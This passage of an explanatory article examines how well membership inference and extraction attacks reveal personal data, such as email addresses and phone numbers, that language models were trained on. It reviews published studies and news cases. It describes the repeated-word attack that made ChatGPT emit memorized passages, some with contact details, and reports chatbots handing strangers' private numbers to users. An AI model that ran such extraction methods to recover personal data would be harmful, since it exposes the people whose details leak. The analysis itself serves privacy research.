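The first ratio is close to 1, so the attack correctly treats the low loss as uninformative. This avoids a false positive, but the attack would also have trouble detecting the address if it were in the training data, because training on a predictable address changes the model very little. The exact size of the second ratio depends heavily on the assumed bell curves, but the evidence is strong in any case.

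On the image classifier, the likelihood ratio attack identified 8.4% of the training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a small GPT-2 model trained 20 times on each of its Wikipedia sentences, it identified 1.4%, compared with 0.1% for the loss attack.

### When few of the candidates are members

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most flagged records can still be non-members. Suppose a tester has 100,000 addresses, of which 200 (0.2%) were in the training data. The attack catches 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the performance of one of the better-informed attacks described below. It will flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, so less than 1% of the flagged addresses are members. In general,

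share of flagged records that are members = (TPR × m) ÷ (TPR × m + FPR × (1 − m))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and m is the share of candidates that are members.

| Members among the candidates | Members among the flagged records |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

Researchers usually test attacks on pools that are half members, as in the last row, so a flag looks far more reliable than it would be in a search through mostly unseen records. Even if an attack flagged all 200 members, about five out of six flagged addresses would be false positives if it also flagged 1% of the non-members.

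A stricter threshold helps only if false positives fall faster than true positives. The same attack identified 0.19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that threshold, it would flag about 100 non-members among the 100,000 addresses and probably no members.

### Tests that can be passed without the model

To measure a false-positive rate, researchers need non-members that resemble the members. For released models, they have often used text written after the training data ended. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested whether simple classifiers could tell the two groups apart without using the language model. The classifiers did better than the best published attack on all eight evaluation datasets they examined.

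The clearest case is WikiMIA, a dataset whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are from 2023 or later. An attack could do well on WikiMIA just by detecting that a text is old. The best attack caught 43.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while a program that looked for dates in the text caught 52.3% and a classifier based on which words occur caught 94.7%.

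Narrowing the time gap reduces the problem but does not remove it. One dataset compared scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack identified 2.5% of members, and checking for a short list of telltale words identified 2.7%. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

Address tests can have the same flaw. If the members come from Enron emails and the non-members from recent web pages, the two groups differ in their domains, email providers and surrounding text. A model might predict one group more easily for any of these reasons.

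Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) still used WikiMIA in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* to test an attack designed to avoid mistaking predictable text for training data. Their score is the loss minus a multiple of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was before each token. A low loss therefore counts for less where the model was already nearly certain, as with "holt" after "varn". This addresses the right problem, but better results on WikiMIA are weak evidence that the attack detects membership.

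### What strong attacks achieve on larger models

Until recently, it was unclear whether attacks on language models failed because they were poorly designed or because there was little to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood ratio attack at a much larger scale than before. They trained over 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of the same web text, so members and non-members did not differ in date or source.

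When the tested models were trained once on a typical amount of data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's AUC was 0.553. Training on the data ten times raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model to 0.797, but developers of large models rarely repeat all their data that often.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker an even better reference model. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They chose each new document by coin flip from a pair matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's released model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it shows how the model would have turned out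 without the inserted documents.

Attacks without a reference model had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566 on 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared only once, and none identified more than 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The highest of these AUCs came from a score almost identical to Ke and colleagues', except that it averages over all tokens instead of only the first occurrence of each. With the nearly perfect reference model, the AUC rose to 0.767, but the attack identified only 3.8% of members at the same false-positive rate. Adjusting for how noisy each document's score was raised this to 8.8%.

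No outsider has such a reference. A model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good, with an AUC of 0.745. The publicly released checkpoint from just before the final stage gave only 0.603.

The experiment also shows on a large scale why a convention learned from a person's colleagues can look like membership. Training on the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted made papers they never inserted more predictable too. This increase was 0.042 per token (in natural logarithms), almost twice the additional 0.023 from inserting a paper itself. Wei and colleagues' invented biographies showed the same effect, and matched non-members correct for it here too.

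Accuracy also depends on the type of text and on repetition. With the nearly perfect reference and a separate threshold for each source, the attack detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a single threshold for papers, it detected 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The last two figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

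Testing a group of documents is much easier than testing a single document. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect the use of the inserted documents about 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester with a good reference model and suitable controls might therefore be able to show that a model had trained on Brackwater's staff pages, but not that Ilse's page was among them. Both experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters, so they don't settle how well the attacks work on the largest commercial models.

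### Eight attacks on text containing email addresses

Luo and colleagues tried eight attacks on about 24,500 passages in 25 languages. Each passage contained an email address and some surrounding text. The attacks included the loss, a comparison with BLOOM (a separate multilingual model) and two versions of the neighbour test, one of which replaced names and contact details with invented ones. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the attacks caught between 1.32% and 1.70% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for random flagging.

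Even the small lead in AUROC is partly an artifact. Luo and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no result can be below 0.5 and random variation always pushes the average up. With 500 members and 500 non-members in a language, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.515. The average for English was 0.525.

They conclude that the attacks are ineffective for detecting personal data and that the privacy risk is limited. The first conclusion fits the other evidence, but the second doesn't follow. As with their prefix completion test, many of the supposed members may not have been in the model's training data. If 2% of them were real members, even a perfect attack would have an AUROC of only 0.51 and would flag about 3% of the supposed members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

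BLOOM is also a weak reference because its developers used different training data and methods. Each passage has at least 50 tokens, only a few of which belong to the address, so an attack could succeed by detecting the surrounding text even if the model hadn't memorized the address.

### False positives among similar records

An attack with a low overall false-positive rate can have a much higher rate on non-members that resemble members. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took the images that an attack most confidently labeled as members, then searched another collection for similar images that were not in the training data. In one test with a small image classifier, the likelihood ratio attack's false-positive rate rose from 0.034% on ordinary non-members to about 1.1% on the lookalikes. Another attack's rate rose from about 0.003% to over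 5%.

Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can detect a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training data. They propose comparing each flagged record with others from the same group, much as forensic scientists account for a person's ancestry when they calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match.

The experiments used image classifiers, so the exact increases may not apply to language models. But work addresses have very close neighbours, which is another reason to take controls from the same employer.

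### The dispute over training-data proofs

Writers and publishers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work want to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such evidence is unsound for commercial models, because nobody outside the company can establish the false-positive rate. The relevant rate is how often the test would flag the record if the company had trained the same model without it. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model.

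The false-positive rate measured on other records in the same model can differ from the rate for a particular record. Suppose that models trained without Ilse's page would still give it a low loss half the time, because of random variation in training, but would always give every other unseen page a high loss. A tester who checked thousands of other unseen pages would estimate a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for Ilse's page is 50%.

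Zhang and colleagues accept a ranking test that ranks the record against alternatives that could equally well have been published in its place. The false-positive rate is then an average over the possible choices, as in the conformal test. But they object to the usual ways of finding alternatives. Later texts differ in content and style. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but the cutoff date may be wrong, and the developer may have collected the source of those texts months earlier.

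Other researchers have proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that the final version is usually more polished than the drafts, and that publishing it can change the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because of the reviews and articles about him. Similarly, if other sites copied Ilse's address from a conference page, a model could learn the address without training on that page.

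They accept three kinds of evidence instead:

- **Random canaries.** A publisher hides a random code in a page, where only web crawlers are likely to find it, and later checks how highly the model ranks it, as in the canary experiments.
- **Watermarks.** The publisher uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then checks whether the model's output favours them too. This can work when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark, but that is far more text than one person's web pages could supply.
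- **Extraction of long passages.** If a short prompt makes the model produce several sentences of a distinctive text, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The last argument doesn't apply to most work email addresses. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate for extraction as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A 50-token passage has an enormous number of plausible outputs. Ilse's email address has about ten if the domain is known, so a tester who tried five prompts could have a false-positive rate of around 50%.

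Their objection does not apply when researchers control the training, because they can train models with and without a record and measure the false-positive rate directly, as Hayes and colleagues did. Membership inference is also useful for finding possible training text in a model's output, provided that someone then checks the results against the training data.

### Membership without extraction

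A failed attack does not show that the model memorized nothing. The score may be too crude, or the reference model too different from the target model. The effect of a single document also fades during training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted near the start of the final stage retained at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. For a guessable address, there may be little to detect, because the model would have given it a high probability without having seen it.

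A successful attack does not show that anyone could extract the record. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack on the 140-million-parameter model ranked as most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. Training had made these texts slightly more probable, which was enough for the attack to detect but far too little for the model to reproduce them.

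## Identifiers that models produce unasked

In most of the tests so far, researchers checked the model's answer against a particular record they had chosen in advance. But models also produce phone numbers and email addresses when nobody has asked about the people they belong to. A chatbot may give a stranger's number as a shop's helpline, or a model may add contact details to a text it makes up. DeepSeek-V3.1's list of Enron addresses is one example. In these cases any real person's identifier can count as a hit, so a guess can match in many more ways.

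### How often an invented number is real

If a model invents n identifiers, the expected number of chance matches is

chance matches = n × (K ÷ V)

where V is the number of valid identifiers of that form, and K is how many of them are on the list that the researchers check against. The list might cover every identifier in use, or only those in a collection of text.

A North American phone number has ten digits, and neither the first nor the fourth can be 0 or 1. That leaves 8 × 100 × 8 × 100 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion valid numbers. If 800 million of them are in use, one invented number in eight would reach somebody, so a model that invented 1,000 numbers would produce about 125 real ones without having memorized any. If researchers instead checked the 1,000 against a collection of web pages containing 20 million different numbers, only about 3 would match.

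| What the model invents | What counts as a match | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Any of 800 million numbers in use | 1 in 8 |
| Phone number | Any of 20 million numbers on web pages | 1 in 320 |
| Name, area code and phone number | The named person's own number, if the area code is right | 1 in 8 million |
| Random 128-bit key | Any of a trillion keys on web pages | About 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ |

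The third row shows why a full contact block is much stronger evidence than a bare number. The email address may add little, because a model can build it from the name, and the model can infer the area code from the street address. But the other seven digits of the phone number have to match that one person's number.

The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to invent any valid number, but real models produce some digits and area codes more often than others. If only half of the possible area codes exist and the model uses only those, V is half as large and the chance of a match doubles.

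### GPT-2 and the 32 texts with contact details

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports the GPT-2 experiment that Wallace and colleagues described. The prompts were empty or contained a few words of unrelated web text, so they named nobody in particular.

Carlini and colleagues checked the 1,800 selected texts in two steps. First, one of four researchers searched the web for each text and marked it as memorized if a substantial part of it matched a page exactly. Then OpenAI searched its unpublished training data for the same texts. A text counted as a match if all its three-token sequences occurred close together in the data. Carlini and colleagues note that this second search can produce false positives.

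GPT-2 generated 600,000 texts, of which the researchers read 1,800. They counted 604 different texts as memorized. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. The 16 texts with private individuals' contact details are about 1 in 37,500 of all the texts generated, but this is a minimum because the researchers did not read the rest.

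Some of the matches cannot be due to chance. The researchers found 21 random sequences with at least 50 bits of entropy, so each had at least 10¹⁵ possible values. Even if the training data contained a million such sequences and each of the 600,000 texts included one, the expected number of chance matches would be about 0.0005. One of the 21 sequences was a 128-bit identifier that occurred in a single training document.

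The 32 texts with contact details are more varied. A name with the right street address and phone number can't be a coincidence, but the category also includes social media handles, which may be easy to guess. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much of the surrounding text matched. The researchers were cautious in at least one respect, since they excluded several working web addresses whose source they couldn't find.

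They also found texts that combined memorized passages about different people. In one, GPT-2 described a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the murderer. A model could join a memorized phone number to the wrong name in the same way, so an answer can misidentify the number's owner and still reveal a number from the training data.

### ChatGPT and the word "poem"

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model sometimes switched to unrelated text, part of which it copied from its training data. With $200 of queries, they extracted over 10,000 different memorized passages.

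OpenAI had not published this model's training data either, so the researchers built a substitute from four public collections totaling nine terabytes of text. They counted an output as memorized if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this text and was not too repetitive. They chose that length by comparing the text with news articles written after the collections were complete. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, which they doubled to be safe.

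This rule excludes coincidence for most text. It is less convincing for predictable text, such as an alphabetical list of countries, because a model can write that without copying any particular page. The matches included such a list, but also an email signature with someone's contact details, which is not predictable in this way. The rule also misses many matches, since the researchers found 150 of 494 outputs when they searched the web by hand, compared with 70 in the substitute collection.

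Nasr and colleagues used a looser check for personal data. They took 15,000 outputs and used search patterns and a language model to mark anything that looked like personal data, including names, birthdays and social media handles. They then looked up only the marked string, rather than 50 tokens of text. They found a match in 16.9% of the outputs. Those were 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data.

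Whether an 85.8% match rate rules out chance depends on the type of identifier. If the nine terabytes contained 100 million different North American phone numbers, a randomly invented number would match one of them only 1.6% of the time, so guessing could not produce a rate near 85.8%. But a common name or a birthday is almost certain to occur somewhere in nine terabytes, whether the model recalled it or made it up. Because the 85.8% covers all types together, it doesn't show how many of the matches the model had memorized.

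Elsewhere, the researchers write that they recovered the personal details of "dozens of individuals", far fewer people than one would expect from 2,535 outputs. Repetition probably doesn't explain the gap, since the model produced over 93% of the memorized passages only once. Many of the matches may have been only names, or the contact details of organizations.

A quick control would be to alter each marked string and look it up again. The researchers could replace the last four digits of a phone number, or pair a first name with someone else's surname. If 80% of the altered names also matched, a match on a name would be very weak evidence that the model had memorized it.

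The 16.9% also doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. With an earlier attack, which asked the model to repeat a few random tokens and continue, 0.02% of the generated tokens belonged to memorized passages. The repeated-word attack raised that share about 150-fold. It did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried.

### Two thousand real phone numbers

Luo and colleagues gave language models open-ended requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses" in 32 languages. Each model generated 20,000 texts of 256 tokens for each language and type of identifier, or about 328 million tokens per model. The 13-billion-parameter model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. These were 0.29% of the email addresses and 0.28% of the phone numbers it generated, which implies that it generated about 48,000 addresses and 740,000 phone numbers in all.

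In most countries, far more than 0.28% of valid phone numbers are in use. "Real" must therefore mean that the number was on some list, probably one drawn from web text, not that it was in use. Interpreting the 0.28% requires knowing what share of valid numbers that list contains.

| Share of valid numbers on the list | Expected chance matches among 740,000 | Remaining hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74 | 2,000 |
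| 0.05% | 370 | 1,704 |
| 0.28% | 2,072 | 2 |

A country with nine-digit numbers has a billion possible numbers, and 0.28% of those is 2.8 million. A large web collection could well contain that many for a big country, but probably not for a small one. The pattern that Luo and colleagues used to find phone numbers in web pages also accepted as few as six digits after the country code. Six digits allow only a million possible numbers, so 2,800 listed numbers would be enough to reach 0.28%. Chance could explain anything from a small part of the 2,074 hits to all of them.

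Researchers could build a better baseline from the same output by swapping the last four digits among generated phone numbers that share an area code, then looking up the new combinations. This would keep each area code and ending as common as before but break up any number the model had memorized. Because the counts are large and few numbers repeat, the test could detect an excess of about 130 numbers, or 6% of the hits. For email addresses, researchers could swap the local parts among domains in the same way.

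The email addresses are harder to interpret without this test. Luo and colleagues note that the outputs often included general addresses starting with "info" or "service". A model that puts "info" in front of a real company's domain will often be right, and the address doesn't belong to a person anyway.

The results for different model sizes are some evidence that the models produced real identifiers by chance rather than from memory. The 1.3-billion-parameter model produced 217 real email addresses (0.34%) and 2,015 real phone numbers (0.23%). A model ten times as large would normally memorize considerably more, but the larger model produced fewer real email addresses and only a slightly higher share of real phone numbers.

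Luo and colleagues conclude that leakage without clues is negligible. The low percentages alone don't establish this, because they also depend on how many wrong numbers the model generates. If the model had memorized all 2,074 real numbers, it would have revealed them despite also generating 738,000 others. An outsider would have trouble picking out the real ones, though, which limits the harm.

They also point out that none of these hits were among the identifiers the model had produced in their prefix completion and name query tests. But there was little chance of overlap, because the model had completed only 118 phone numbers in the prefix test. If the list contained 10 million numbers and the 2,074 hits were a random selection from it, the expected overlap would be about 0.02 numbers, whether the model had memorized the hits or guessed them.

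### Why a chatbot's wrong number is hard to trace

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and put the results into the prompt, so the model can also copy a phone number from those results that was never in its training data. Cue overlap would be 1 in such a case, but the user can't check because they don't see the full prompt.

*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven models with 178 prompts about well-known brands. The models gave a phone number for 91% of the prompts, and 64% matched the brand's own customer service page. The 36% error rate is rough, because the agency reports 68% accuracy for the least accurate model, which can't be higher than the overall 64% unless the two figures have different denominators. Third-party sites, such as directories with outdated numbers, made up 59% of the sources the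 models cited. A wrong number taken from one of these sites is the web page's error, so it isn't evidence that the model memorized or guessed the number.

Several checks can help to separate the explanations:

| Check | If the model recalled the number | If it guessed | If it used a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results in the company's logs | Number absent | Number absent | Number present |
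| Same question with web search off | Number often returns | Number rarely returns, unless the model has a default number | Number rarely returns |
| Search of the training data | Number present | Present only by coincidence | Present or absent |
| Probability compared with the same number with other final digits | Much higher | Similar, unless it is a default number | Similar |

 A default number is one that the model falls back on for many different questions, whatever the reason.

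Only the company can check its logs, and few outsiders can search the training data or read the probabilities. Asking the chatbot again is easier but less informative, because the company may have changed the model or blocked the number. Chat models can also fail to repeat text they have memorized. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already revealed, it completed the last 50 tokens in only 3.5% of cases, while a closely related model without the chat format did so in 75%. The chatbot's explanation of where a number came from is no help, because it generates that explanation like any other text.

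### A number for a train company

The Guardian reported in June 2025 that a man waiting for a train had asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for a contact number for the operator, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the private mobile number of an unconnected WhatsApp user in Oxfordshire. Meta said that the number was publicly available and shared five digits with the correct helpline.

The shared digits suggest that the model began the right number and guessed the rest. British mobile numbers have eleven digits and start with 07. If the two numbers share their first five digits, the remaining six allow a million possibilities. If 40% of those numbers were in use, two out of five such errors would reach a stranger, even if the model had memorized nothing about that person.

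However, the number was public, which suggests that it came from the training data or a web search. If one in 50 mobile numbers in use appears on a website, an improvised number that happened to reach someone would be public only 2% of the time, whereas a number from either of those sources would nearly always be public. But a public number with no connection to the helpline would match the helpline's three digits after 07 only about once in 1,000 times.

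The model may have started the helpline number and then continued with a different, memorized number that began with the same digits, which would explain both facts. To test this, Meta could turn off web search, give the model the question and the first five digits, and rank all one million possible endings by probability. If the test is repeated with the question reworded, the ending the model gave would probably rank near the top if it was memorized, and would be unlikely to if it was improvised. Meta could also check the logs to see whether the assistant had searched the web.

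Futurism described another case, in which Meta's assistant repeatedly gave strangers a journalist's phone number as its own. Random invention would not keep producing the same number. Journalists often publish a number for tips, so recall and web search are both plausible, but the cause remains unclear.

### The reports of May 2026

MIT Technology Review published an article on chatbots and phone numbers on May 13, 2026. It covered ongoing research at the University of Washington, according to *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab.

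Two of the cases also appear in apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%*. In one, Google's Gemini gave a software engineer's mobile number as the WhatsApp contact for PayBox, a payment service that offers no customer support on WhatsApp. He asked for the number to be deleted, but messages kept arriving daily. Gemini could not have slightly altered PayBox's correct WhatsApp number, because there was none, but it could have altered one of the company's other phone numbers. Separate random guesses are very unlikely to have produced the same number so often. The repetition fits a memorized number, a default number or a web page that Gemini kept finding, and Google could immediately tell from its logs whether it was a web page.

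In the other case, a researcher found that Gemini displayed a colleague's personal number in response to a search for her contact information. The query named one particular person, so Gemini is very unlikely to have produced her number by chance. It is unclear whether Gemini recalled the number or found it on the web. Running the same query with search off would help, but a failure to produce the number would not rule out recall.

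Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave its reporter an old address and phone number. Outdated details are just as hard to guess as current ones. They could come from old training data or from an old page that is still online.

A chatbot can also give a real number for the wrong organization. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend* describes how bank staff in Australia used ChatGPT to look up a company's number for a customer and passed on one that belonged to a director of a different company with a similar name. ChatGPT is much more likely to have confused the two names than to have produced the number by chance, but it could have confused them from memory or during a web search. Any sources ChatGPT cited would be the first thing to check.

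### One number for a pharmacy, a bike shop and a restaurant

Pérez Colomé (November 2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* that, between August and October, a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, and others were looking for a laser treatment, a used mountain bike or a car wash. Where he could establish the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian-speaking cook looking for work at a restaurant.

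Independent random guesses can't explain this. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, so 100 million possible numbers start with 6. Even if chatbots had invented a million of these at random, the chance that at least one number would appear eight times is less than one in a trillion.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) includes explanations from two researchers. Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on commercial web pages that became part of the training data. The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the number need not have been in the training data, because language models don't generate digits evenly and may produce some combinations repeatedly. Google said the number might be a hallucination, meaning an invented answer.

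The ChatGPT case suggests a common source, because models from two companies are unlikely to produce the same nine digits unless both learned them from similar data or found them on the same page. But this evidence comes from a single contact. Simple recall doesn't easily explain the variety of businesses, since an old company's number would lead to calls for that company, not for a pharmacy, a bike shop and a restaurant. A placeholder number that a web designer had left on many sites would explain both the matching digits and the variety of businesses. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is evidence against the models having found it through a live search, though the pages may have since disappeared.

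Anyone with access to the models could test for a default number by turning off web search and asking each model for the phone numbers of 1,000 invented Spanish businesses, in the same wording the real customers used. If the engineer's number kept coming up, the model would be giving it by default, whatever the business. Google and OpenAI would then have to search their training data, including pages from before 2021, to find out whether the model had learned the number from a page or produced it because it favors some digits over others.
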